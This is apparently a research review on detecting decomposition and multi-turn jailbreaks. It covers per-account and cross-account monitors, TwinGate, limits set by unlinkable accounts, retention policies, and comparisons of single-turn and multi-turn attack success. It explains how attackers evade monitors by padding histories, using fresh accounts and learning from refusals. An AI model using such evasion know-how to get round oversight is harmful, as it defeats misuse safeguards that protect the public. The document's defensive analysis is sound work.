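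The multiple-choice format, however, exaggerates the advantage of decomposition. Assuming four options per question, random guessing would score 25%, more than any jailbreak achieved against GPT-5. A refusal scores nothing, whereas the decomposition attacker's own model can still pick an option when GPT-5 refuses to help. If GPT-5 refused every question that the best single-turn attack got wrong, and the attacker then guessed the answers, that attack's score would rise from 18.7% to about 39%, and decomposition's lead would shrink from 32 percentage points to about 12. Picking the correct option is also much easier than writing out a working procedure, and the option counted as correct is only the one that three models agreed on.

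Not all of the smaller questions looked harmless. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions, so its refusal training stopped more than half of them individually. Attackers can get better at splitting questions without handling anything harmful. The best results came from a weak model trained on 700 examples of how to split up ordinary exam questions.

### Watching one account

The smallest step beyond checking a single conversation is to check everything one user has asked. Brown and colleagues compare the two approaches by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard 3, applied to one prompt at a time, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on pieces of decomposed questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these to 0.89 and 0.76.

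One per-user monitor initially read only the user's most recent prompts. An attacker can defeat this version by sending harmless prompts until the monitor no longer reads the harmful ones. The improved version scores every prompt and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious, however old. A language model then processes the saved prompts together and classifies whether the user is trying to do something harmful.

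With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, probably because a model built to classify single messages is poor at detecting what thirty messages have in common. Even at an AUC of 0.86, the innocent user would look more suspicious than the attacker in about one in seven random pairings of the two.

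Padding also remained a problem. In the test, a user's history held up to 400 prompts. If the attacker's pieces look harmless enough, a few dozen of the harmless prompts will score higher and push the attacker's pieces out of the buffer. The false-positive rate also rose considerably as attackers added more padding. The approach assumes that each attacker uses only one account.

### Watching everyone

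Brown and colleagues dropped that assumption in their 2026 study. They first built the attack they wanted to catch, in which a supervising model splits a hacking exercise into ordinary engineering jobs and gives each one to a different agent in a fresh context. The supervisor, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, solved none of the harder exercises by itself. It solved between 36.7% and 40% of them when it directed agents running GPT-5.2, a stronger model that never saw the whole task. A monitor that read one transcript at a time caught about 20% of these attacks. At the same false-positive rate, it caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation.

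One defence gives each new transcript a suspicion score and groups it with similar transcripts from other accounts. If a group collects enough moderately suspicious transcripts, a language model reads the worst of them together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. This noticeably delays only about 1% of requests, because most never reach the last step.

The researchers hid the attacks in simulated traffic with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

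| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One transcript at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouped transcripts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One transcript at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouped transcripts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Grouping helps, but not dramatically. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. The false-positive rates are too high for automatic blocking. Brown and colleagues also found that the advantage of grouping narrows as harmless traffic grows, and real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations per attack.

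Two months of red-teaming gave a more encouraging result. Six people sent more than 100,000 attacks through 1,159 user identities, and the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak send many versions of it, which resemble one another even when they come from different accounts. Such a monitor therefore has a good chance of detecting the long run of similar queries that Boundary Point Jailbreaking needs.

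### Matching requests by their aim

*TwinGate*, from April 2026, goes furthest and ignores accounts. Sun and colleagues try to recognise pieces of the same harmful task from their text alone. Ordinary measures of similarity won't do this, because a question about wiring and one about fertiliser have almost nothing in common unless the reader already suspects a bomb.

The system uses two encoders, which are models that turn a text into a list of numbers so that related texts get similar lists. One is an ordinary encoder that represents what the text literally says. The researchers trained the other to represent the aim behind it. They gave each harmful task and all its pieces the same label, and trained the encoder to produce similar lists for texts that shared a label. They used harmless requests only as examples whose lists should differ from those of the harmful texts. Including the undivided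 task helped a lot, because very different pieces could all be matched to it.

When request $t$ arrives, the system first checks whether it is nearly identical to an earlier request. If so, it gives the same verdict as before, so that a popular harmless question doesn't become suspicious by being popular. Otherwise it blocks the request if

$$\max_{j<t}\; z_t \cdot z_j > \tau,$$

where $z_t$ is the new request's list of numbers from the second encoder, the $z_j$ are those of all earlier requests, and $\tau$ is a threshold. The dot product is large when two requests seem to share an aim.

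The first piece of an attacker's task nearly always gets through because the system has nothing to match it with yet. On tasks outside the training data, the system blocked at least one piece of 77% of harmful tasks, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. The first block came at request 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received one or two answers.

The defence did even better against an attacker who could keep trying. It cut the attack program's success rate from 99% to about 9%, because the system stored every failed attempt, which made the next one easier to recognise. Rewording each piece raised the rate to 16%. An attacker with a full copy of the second encoder, who could calculate how to avoid a match, reached 18%.

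Memory is a practical limit. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory holds about 6 million requests, so it would fill up in 100 minutes at the 1,000 requests per second used in one test. Sun and colleagues found they could merge similar requests and store only a quarter as many with little loss, even when the attacker spaced the pieces as far apart as possible.

The choice of harmless traffic matters more than any of this. That traffic came from general collections of instructions and chats, such as coding exercises and everyday questions. Few of those users asked for the same things as the attackers, so the system could do well by recognising unusual subjects. The test doesn't show how well the system would do if many innocent people asked for the same pieces.

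### One person or three strangers

*TwinGate*'s lead author, Bowen Sun, took up that question four months later and reached a much more pessimistic answer. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* distinguishes a linkable group, the requests a service can connect, from an access coalition, the answers one party can combine. Harm depends on the coalitions, but a safeguard observes the groups. An attacker with five accounts is one coalition that appears as five groups. A company account with a thousand customers behind it is one group that contains many coalitions.

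Three accounts might each request one piece of a three-part harmful task. They could belong to one person who combines the answers, or to three strangers who each have an honest use for their piece and never meet. If the wording, timing and account details are the same in both cases, any rule based on what the service can observe must treat the requests the same way. A rule that allows all three lets the attack succeed in the first case, and a rule that blocks any of them turns away an honest user in the second.

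More computing power can't solve this problem. The provider could use a larger model to judge the requests, check the replies, or inspect the model's activations, but the results would be the same in both worlds because they depend only on the requests. The provider can tell the two worlds apart only with outside information about who receives the answers.

The argument holds only if the attacker leaves no trace that connects the accounts, even when the safeguard can see every available clue, including payment and network details where the service has them. Real attackers are often careless, as the red-teaming of the grouping monitor showed. So the argument is that tracking traffic works only as well as the evidence linking the accounts, not that it is useless.

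### How much blocking would it take?

A provider that can't tell attackers from honest users can still block a share of all requests for the pieces. Suppose it blocks 1% of them, independently and regardless of who is asking. A three-piece task then gets through at the first attempt with probability

$$0.99^3 \approx 0.970,$$

or 97% of the time. If the attacker may retry each blocked piece once from a new account, the probability rises to

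$$(1 - 0.01^2)^3 \approx 0.9997.$$

To stop even half of the first attempts, the provider would have to block about 21% of requests for each piece, including those from honest users.

A cleverer provider would concentrate on one piece of each task, since an attacker who lacks any piece fails. The best choice is the piece that the fewest honest people want. Sun and colleagues prove that if attackers and honest users look alike and everybody gets one attempt, the lowest success rate that any safeguard can guarantee across all the tasks is

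$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right).$$

Here $B$ is the expected number of honest requests the provider is willing to block, and $D$ is the number of honest requests for the rarest piece of each task, summed over all tasks. With three equally popular pieces and 1% of honest requests blocked, the formula again gives 97%, so concentrating on one piece helps only if some pieces are rarer than others.

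The dataset contains 11,393 honest requests. Stopping every attack would mean blocking 1,998 of them, or 17.5%. If the provider can block at most 1% of honest requests, or about 114, at least 94% of attacks still succeed.

#### Regular customers and newcomers

These results change if honest users are recognisable. Suppose that most honest requests for a piece come from the same few companies, month after month, while attackers always use new accounts. The provider can then refuse each new account's first request for the key piece. Each honest company loses only one request, but an attacker who uses a new account for every request never gets the piece. In the dataset, this rule stopped every first attempt and refused 0.8% of honest requests. When honest users also came through new accounts, it refused 17.5% of their requests.

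Nobody outside the companies knows which of these cases is closer to real traffic. Across hundreds of random arrangements between them, a rule of this kind that blocked 1% of honest requests typically left attackers succeeding about 80% of the time, with a range of roughly 36% to 91%.

#### Retries

Retries then undo much of the benefit. When the provider can recognise regular customers and the limit is still 1%, the lowest attack success rate it can achieve rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. The rate rises because the provider has to keep refusing, and honest people retry too, so each of them can use up several of the blocks the limit allows.

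This part of the result depends on how one measures the burden on honest users. If one counts the people who never get their answer, rather than the refusals they meet along the way, Sun and colleagues' formula gives the same limit for any number of retries. Sixteen refusals of one person then count no more than one. I expect a provider to care about both measures, but the number of people who never get an answer seems more important.

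Attackers who retry also learn from each refusal which wording or kind of account to avoid next time, whereas the provider doesn't find out whether the refusal was correct. In simulations, an attacker who always used the same approach succeeded 47.2% of the time, while one who used a standard trial-and-error method to learn from refusals succeeded 99.4% of the time.

### The test on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues then tested actual defences, on programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose. A task qualified only if two commercial models refused it outright, the attacker's own model couldn't do it alone, a commercial model answered every piece when asked separately, and the assembled program passed automatic tests. Passing these tests is stronger evidence of a working attack than multiple-choice answers. Of 491 candidates, 262 tasks qualified, and 91 of those had at least ten honest requests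 for every piece, with 365 pieces in total.

The researchers generated the 11,393 honest requests by rewriting each piece for an innocent setting and checking that the answer still worked. In each run, they randomly chose which of the equivalent requests belonged to the attacker, so no defence could succeed by recognising a writing style. A defence could block at most 1% of the honest requests for these pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

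| Defence | Attacks that succeeded at the first attempt | Honest requests for the same pieces blocked |
|---|---|---|
| *TwinGate* | 100% | 0% |
| Grouping monitor, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Monitor with a running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of every piece, one record for all traffic | 0% | 22.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of every piece, one record per account | 100% | 0% |
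| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The systems in the first two rows had done well in their own tests, but here they blocked nothing because they needed very strict thresholds to stay within the limits. The comparison is somewhat unfair to *TwinGate*, which read only the first 64 tokens of requests that were typically over a thousand tokens long. Fixing this made it better at recognising the pieces, but it still had no usable setting. The grouping monitor and the running-summary monitor both used a very small language model, with 2 billion parameters, and a larger one would presumably have done better.

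Better judgement can't close the gap, though, as the last three rows show. Two of these defences have exact information about what each request contributes to each task. One keeps a single record for all users, so it combines the requests of strangers and blocks more than a fifth of the honest ones. The other keeps a record for each account, so an attacker can evade it by using new accounts. Only the impossible defence in the last row, which has information about where the answers go, stops the attacks without blocking honest requests.

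The defences were tested on 11 families of tasks they had not seen before. With many honest requests for each attack request, every defence that stayed within both limits let at least 99% of attacks through on the first attempt and all of them by the second. With only one honest request per attack request, the running-summary monitor let 40% through on the first attempt and 84% within five attempts.

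The strength of the objection therefore depends on how many honest people want the same pieces. Public data don't show that number, so the researchers had to choose it themselves. It must be large for ordinary programming functions but could be very small for some steps in making a weapon. Many of the honest people who ask about those steps may also work at laboratories that a provider could check. So the objection is strongest for cybercrime and perhaps a good deal weaker for biology, although the study tested only programming.

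This also explains why the grouping monitor did better in its own study, where the harmless traffic came from records of coding and web-browsing agents. Few of those agents were doing anything like the attackers' exercises.

### Making new accounts harder to get

The proofs assume that new, unconnected accounts cost the attacker nothing. A provider can try to change that.

Account bans are the usual sanction, but they do little when replacement accounts are cheap. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that Anthropic blocks people in China from opening accounts, yet everyone he knows there has one, because resellers supply them. A resold account may also carry requests from many unrelated people, which makes an attacker among them harder to identify. In a pure decomposition attack, no account does anything that would justify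 a ban.

Gleave prefers a minimum deposit to identity checks. A deposit makes each new account more expensive without requiring anyone to prove who they are. With a hypothetical minimum of $50 in prepaid credit, splitting a task into twelve pieces and using a new account for each would cost $600 up front. This might deter a bored teenager, and it would push others to reuse accounts, which would let a per-user monitor check several pieces together. It wouldn't deter a government or a well-funded criminal gang, and it would shut out some honest students. The attacker can also spend the credit on later tasks, so the real cost is less than $600.

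Identity checks could link accounts to the people who use them. Brown and colleagues suggest that AI providers could build on the checks banks already have to make on their customers, and add that constantly switching accounts may itself look odd. If every account belonged to a verified person, one attacker could no longer pose as three strangers. But three accomplices could still ask for one piece of a harmful request each, and a lone attacker could buy stolen identities or send one piece to Anthropic and the next to OpenAI. Identity checks would also require everybody who wants help with a private matter to give their name to a company that may be storing the conversation.

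Vetted access restricts a model to customers the provider has approved. Anthropic does this with its Mythos models, which its *Covered Models* lists as available only to approved partners. This is the most reliable of the three remedies, because an attacker can't open a new account without passing the vetting. It also has the largest drawback, since nearly everyone goes without the model, and it can't work for models that companies want to sell to the public.

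### What providers keep

A provider can compare requests over days or weeks only if it stores them. Anthropic's current rule, which covers all its Fable and Mythos models since June 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, requires it to keep prompts and replies for at least 30 days. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse can be detected only across many requests, which is also the argument for tracking traffic. Before these models, business customers could arrange zero data retention, under which the provider stores nothing after it answers.

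Many of those customers objected. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* (2026) reports that many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5, and that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, wouldn't run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its secret questions. Anthropic can also keep flagged content for up to two years, and approved staff can read it.

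Anthropic has since softened the rule. For a limited time, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic planned to introduce a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases from autumn 2026, which is meant to replace this exception. Customers in the programme can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

OpenAI took the opposite position from Anthropic in August 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises to keep offering zero retention for its best models and introduces Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for patterns across related requests. The text stays in storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption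 keys that only the customer holds. When the system finds something, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity, but its staff don't see the text.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and customers need its approval for zero retention. OpenAI may later withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice. Depending on the case, it may then keep the customer's content in encrypted logs without human review, or let staff read content that its classifiers have flagged.

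Customers have good reasons to care where their text is stored, because thieves can steal it and courts can demand it. In the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention, because there was nothing to preserve. Private Safety Processing slightly weakens the protection that zero retention gives, since a copy of the text now exists on a server and software has to decrypt it to scan it.

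Thirty days of records give providers a good defence against attackers who reuse their accounts. Providers can notice a user who rewords a refused request several hundred times, and can reconstruct a campaign like the one that used Claude Code against thirty targets after it has happened. The records are much less useful against someone who splits a task into pieces and buys a new account for each piece or waits five weeks between pieces. Such attackers are even harder to catch when customers control the storage. If someone sends half of the pieces through one customer's product and half through another's, each scan covers only half of the task, and neither half may look suspicious enough to report unless OpenAI can compare the two.

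## Do several turns achieve more than repeated single attempts?

Much of the case for judging whole conversations comes from tests in which attackers who can send a model several messages succeed more often than attackers who send only one. The conversation itself may weaken the model's resistance, as supporters of judging whole conversations argue. Or the attacker may just have had more chances, since five messages get five replies and any of them could contain the forbidden help.

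An attacker can also learn from refusals, whether in one conversation or across a series of new chats. If the model refuses because of a particular word, the next prompt can avoid it. In a new chat, the model doesn't see the earlier attempts. Cisco argues for multi-turn testing on the grounds that "Real adversaries iterate," but they can also iterate through separate single-turn attempts.

The answer affects which safeguards a provider should use. If the conversation history makes the model more likely to comply, a monitor that reads the whole conversation could detect the attack. If attacks succeed mainly because of extra attempts, an attacker can make those attempts in separate chats, where a conversation monitor can't connect them. The provider would then do better to make each attempt less likely to succeed, or to count refused requests across an account.

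### Cisco's paired test

In May 2026, Cisco tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI in both ways. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, which makes 30,090 in all. Cisco also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, about 466 per model, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. These used five strategies, such as role-play, gradual escalation and recasting a request after a refusal. The test covered the models without the filters of a finished product. (Some cloud services have built-in filters that testers can't turn off, as Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley point out in their introduction to Cisco's public leaderboard.)

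Across the 15 models, single prompts succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, and multi-turn attacks between 7.89% and 88.30%. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight models. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often against five of those eight, including Gemini 3 Pro, where the success rate was 18.10% for single prompts and 73.35% for multi-turn attacks. They succeeded less often against the other three, all from Amazon's Nova family, with Nova Lite's rate falling from 63.61% to 28.87%.

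Whether the model reasoned before answering mattered almost as much as which model was attacked. Multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.30% of the time when it answered immediately and 43.47% when it reasoned first, a fall of 44.83 points. The success rate of single-turn attacks fell by only about 10 points. Reasoning may help more in conversations because the model can work out where the questions are leading, but this result comes from only one model.

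Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test. Cisco updates its leaderboard as models come out, but its combined score weights single-turn and multi-turn results equally, so it doesn't show the difference between them. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, October 2026) reports some newer multi-turn figures. Within five turns, an automated attack called X-Teaming succeeded on 13.8% of 159 harmful tasks against GPT-5.6 Luna and on 46.5% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Multi-turn attacks still work, but there are no matching single-turn results to compare these figures with.

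### What retries alone would predict

If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and $k$ attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The table applies this formula to Cisco's single-turn rates and compares the results with the multi-turn rates that Cisco measured.

| Model | One prompt (measured) | Five tries (calculated) | Ten tries (calculated) | Multi-turn (measured) |
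|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 10.5% | 19.9% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 13.0% | 24.3% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 21.6% | 38.5% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 63.2% | 86.4% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.15% | 87.6% | 98.5% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 23.98% | 74.6% | 93.6% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 87.5% | 98.4% | 7.89% |

With five tries, the formula closely predicts the results for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok without reasoning. The differences are well within the margin of error, which for Claude Opus 4.5 is about three points either way. GPT-5.4 did nearly twice as badly as the formula predicts, and Gemini 3 Pro did about ten points worse. The calculation is too rough to show that conversation has no effect on Claude and a large one on GPT-5.4.

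#### How many tries a conversation contains

The value of $k$ is an assumption. Cisco reports about 4.8 attacks per conversation, but this probably isn't the number of turns. The 1,456 conversations come to about 97 per model, close to the 96 harmful goals used in an earlier Cisco test of eight open-weight models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025). That test tried five strategies on each goal. If the newer test has the same design, a "conversation" is one goal and an "attack" is one strategy tried on that goal.

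In the earlier test, conversations averaged between five and ten turns. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco's researchers got past the filters of major chatbots within five turns. Any number of tries from five to ten is therefore plausible, and the choice changes the conclusion. With ten tries, the formula predicts 24.3% for GPT-5.4, almost exactly its measured rate, and 19.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, far above its measured rate. GPT-5.4 would then show no effect of conversation, while Claude would seem safer in a conversation than against ten separate prompts.

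#### Why tries are not independent

Some prompts work much better than others, and repeating a bad one achieves little. If 18.1% of the single prompts always worked on Gemini 3 Pro and the rest never did, five tries with each prompt would still succeed for only 18.1% of them, not the 63.2% that the formula gives. The formula is therefore an upper limit for an attacker who only resends the same prompt.

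Song and colleagues measured how far real retries fall short of the formula. They ran five sets of scripted conversations on five models up to ten times each, with two automated judges. With one set, the success rate on GPT-4.1 mini was 40.2% after one try, 50.0% after five and 55.7% after ten. The formula predicts 92.4% after five. In all 50 combinations of prompt set, model and judge, five tries achieved less than the formula predicts, sometimes only slightly. Exact repetition therefore probably explains less of Cisco's multi-turn rates than the table suggests. However, a capable attacker would reword the prompt after each refusal, and could then do better than the formula predicts.

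#### Different prompts

Cisco's single prompts also had different goals from its multi-turn attacks. The single prompts came from a curated bank, and hate speech, profanity and specialised advice had the highest success rates. A model that often produces profanity but rarely helps with weapons could therefore have a high single-turn rate and a low multi-turn one.

The Amazon results make this a serious possibility, because extra tries can't reduce an attacker's chances. Five tries at Nova 2 Lite's single-turn rate would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time, but the multi-turn attacks succeeded only 7.89% of the time. Perhaps a long conversation makes the harmful purpose more obvious to these models, or an early refusal in the history makes further refusals more likely. But the two sets of attacks may also differ greatly in difficulty, which would make the comparison unreliable for the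 other 12 models as well.

Sending the same single prompts three and five times would have been a simple and useful control, but Chang and colleagues list it as future work.

### The effect of budgets and judges

Published success rates for multi-turn attacks also depend on how much searching each attack may do. The best evidence on this is *MT-JailBench*, in which Zhang and colleagues tested five such attacks on the same 159 harmful tasks. They first ran each attack with its original settings, which allowed up to 50 calls to the target model. They then limited each attack to ten calls, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they replaced each attack's own judge with three judges that had to agree. The table shows the success rates on GPT-5.

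| Attack | Original settings | Ten calls | Three judges agree | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

With the smaller budget and stricter judging combined, Chain of Attack fell from first place to third, Foot-in-the-Door fell from second place to last, and Crescendo rose from last to second. On the other three models tested, Crescendo came first. The smaller budget hurt the attacks that restart or backtrack often, as one would expect if much of their success came from extra attempts, but it made almost no difference to Crescendo. Foot-in-the-Door lost little from the smaller budget but lost most of its successes under the stricter judging, so its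 high score came mainly from a lenient judge.

Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between the attacks to find out what made them work. The way an attack writes its messages mattered most. Crescendo and X-Teaming, which write each message in response to the model's last reply, did better than attacks that plan all their messages in advance, which suggests that feedback helps. Repetition also helped. When the team ran Crescendo's single fixed strategy repeatedly with some randomness in the wording, it eventually did about as well as X-Teaming's planned variety of strategies.

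*MT-JailBench* has no single-turn attacks, so it can't show whether conversation adds anything beyond feedback and repetition. It does show that a comparison with unequal budgets or different judges can easily be off by 30 points or more, which is larger than most of the gaps in Cisco's test.

A multi-turn success rate can also consist largely of single-turn successes. *PsychJail* (2026) describes a persuasion attack that may take up to five turns. On each of four models, the median success came on the first turn, and the average was between 1.20 and 1.37 turns. The attack's training rewarded early success, so it's an extreme case. But any test that counts success on any turn will count jailbreaks that needed only the opening message as multi-turn successes.

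### The same request with and without its history

A more direct approach is to compare the same final request with and without the earlier turns. In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) did this with 1,500 scripted five-turn attacks, sending each final request once in each condition. A thousand of the attacks begin with general questions about illegal activities and end with a request for methods under a professional pretext. The other 500 lead up to a request to defend an offensive view in the first person.

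| Model | Illegal activities, alone | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, alone | Offensive content, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
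| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The attacker makes the decisive request only once in both conditions, and the script doesn't change in response to the replies. Retries and feedback therefore can't explain the jump from 0.7% to 33.5% for GPT-4o Mini. This is the clearest evidence that a conversation can weaken a model. The effect is far from universal, however. History made little difference to Claude 3 Haiku or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on offensive content it made GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini refuse more often. (The offensive requests are also a weaker test, because explaining a repugnant view in the first person is not always harmful, and the OpenAI models did so most of the time anyway.)

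Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest a defence they call pretext stripping, in which the safety system judges the final request again without the earlier turns. A stateless safeguard could do this easily. It should work well where the last message is openly harmful, as in these scripts, but it would do little against Crescendo, whose last question often makes no sense without the conversation.

#### Turns or just text

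The experiment compares a request that has its conversation history with one that has no context. An attacker limited to one prompt would write a better prompt than the bare request, and could include the harmless build-up in it. In *M2S*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that multi-turn jailbreaks rewritten as a single prompt often keep their effect and sometimes become more effective. This agrees with Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that a conversation pasted into one prompt had nearly the same effect on a Llama model's activations as the real conversation.

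*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested the same attacks as single prompts and as conversations, and found almost equal average success rates of 21.0% and 24.1%. However, the two formats often succeeded with different attacks. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. With GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt, and some worked only as a single prompt. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) found that combining the parts of a split-up request into one turn made the answers much less harmful. Whether several turns help may therefore depend on the model and on how the attacker merges the text. Newer models could behave differently.

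#### How much of the history an attack needs

Wei and colleagues asked how many of the earlier messages a successful conversation needs. They took the attacker's last few messages, sent them unchanged in a new conversation and let the model write new replies. If $v$ is the score that the original attack reached and $\tilde{v}_k$ the score when only the last $k$ messages remain, the effective horizon is

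$$H = \min\{k : \tilde{v}_k \ge v - \epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance.

They tested two attack methods with up to five turns. On average, about half of the messages were enough for an attack to succeed. For attacks that had originally taken two turns, the averages imply that the last message alone was enough in 54% of cases for one method and 64% for the other. In a larger run, 111 successful five-turn attacks needed 51% of their messages on average. Testing several lengths gives a short sequence several chances to succeed by luck, so the true share of messages needed may be somewhat higher.

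The results support both sides to some extent. Many multi-turn attacks contain one or two messages that would have worked almost by themselves. But half of a five-turn attack is still two or three turns, so some history usually helps. The attacker may also have needed the discarded messages to find the later ones, as Wei and colleagues stress, in which case the early turns helped the search but had no lasting effect on the model.

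Earlier turns can hinder an attacker. When a five-turn attack failed, Wei and colleagues gave it five more turns, either in the same conversation or in a new one started from the shortest history needed to recover the best point the attack had reached. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, continuing raised X-Teaming's success rate from 13.8% to 22.0%, while restarting raised it to 33.9%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because finding the short history takes extra calls to the model that don't seem to count towards the five turns. It still suggests that a stalled attack is more likely to succeed in a new conversation than in the old one.

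An experiment on a defence gives a hint of the same thing. Wei and colleagues retrained TurnGate, the monitor that looks for the reply that completes a harmful capability, using only the current turn's reward for each decision to pass or block. After they adjusted the threshold, it did almost as well as when trained with rewards from the rest of the conversation too. The monitor still read the whole conversation, so this shows only that it can be trained more simply.

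### When attackers get similar numbers of tries

Only a few studies give single-turn and multi-turn attackers comparable resources, and they mostly find small differences. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one AI agent to get another to break its rules. On the hardest tasks, an attacker allowed up to three turns reached a peak success rate of 77.4%, and one limited to a single turn reached 73.1%. The single-turn attacker could write long prompts but learned to use about 70 tokens, so it wasn't replacing the missing turns with a fake conversation. Brown and colleagues let each attack call the target up to twelve times and found that Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, did worse than the best single-turn attack on all five models they tested.

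In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested attempts to manipulate AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attacking model saw every earlier reply and could change its approach over 15 rounds, while the defending model treated each round as a new interaction. The success rate rose from between 0% and 1% after the first round to between 8.3% and 19.0% after 15. This rise can't come from the defender remembering earlier rounds. Repetition alone might account for much of it, since an independent 1% chance of success in each round would give a 14% chance of at least one success in 15 rounds. However, the first-round rates come from only a handful of successes, so they are too imprecise to show how much the attacker gained from seeing earlier replies.

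This result makes it harder to treat Cisco's gaps as evidence about the effect of conversation, because an attacker can get the kind of increase in success that people associate with multi-turn attacks from a model that never receives more than one turn.

Other studies find a clear advantage for conversations, but their comparisons are uneven. The human red-teaming of 2024 changed the attackers as well as the number of turns. Song and colleagues compared multi-turn attacks that they had selected for past success with single prompts from a different attack program. The multi-turn attacks did up to 44.8 points better in the kinds of harm where single prompts did worst. Picking the categories with the lowest single-turn success rates also exaggerates the gain, because some of those rates will have been low by chance.

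A higher average success rate for multi-turn attacks can also come mostly from one technique. *APort Vault* (2026) tested AI agents that make payments and counted their unauthorised transfers. With a forged receipt, single-turn attacks succeeded once in 2,184 attempts and multi-turn attacks 112 times in 2,183. In five other categories combined, single-turn attacks succeeded 9 times and multi-turn attacks 18 times, out of more than 30,000 attempts in each format. Nearly all the extra successes came from forged receipts, so the combined figure doesn't show that conversation makes payment agents generally less safe.

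### An experiment that could settle the matter

A decisive test would separate what the attacker learns from what the model remembers. That takes four conditions.

| Condition | Attacker adapts to earlier replies | Model sees earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt, repeated in new chats | No | No |
| Reworded prompts, each in a new chat | Yes | No |
| A conversation scripted in advance | No | Yes |
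| An adaptive conversation | Yes | Yes |

The important comparison is between an adaptive conversation and reworded prompts sent in new chats. The attacker can learn from refusals in both, but the model sees the earlier turns only in the conversation. If the conversation succeeds more often, the history itself makes the model easier to jailbreak; if the success rates are equal, the advantage of multi-turn attacks comes from the extra attempts informed by earlier refusals. Comparing reworded prompts with repeats of the same prompt would show how much that feedback helps the attacker.

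All four conditions would need the same harmful tasks, the same attacking model and the same number of calls to the target. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) nearly matches the number of calls, giving single-turn attacks roughly as many as conversations of up to five turns. One of its single-turn attacks rewords the prompt after each reply while hiding the earlier attempts from the target, which is the second condition in the table. The target should also choose words with its usual randomness, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends for repeated requests. If it always picked the most likely word, it would refuse an identical prompt the same way every time, which would make the first condition pointless.

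In every condition, the judge should read everything the attacker has collected by the end. Otherwise an attacker who gets half of the answer in one reply and half in another would count as successful in only one format. The researchers should also report success after each call, because one format may succeed sooner and the other catch up later.

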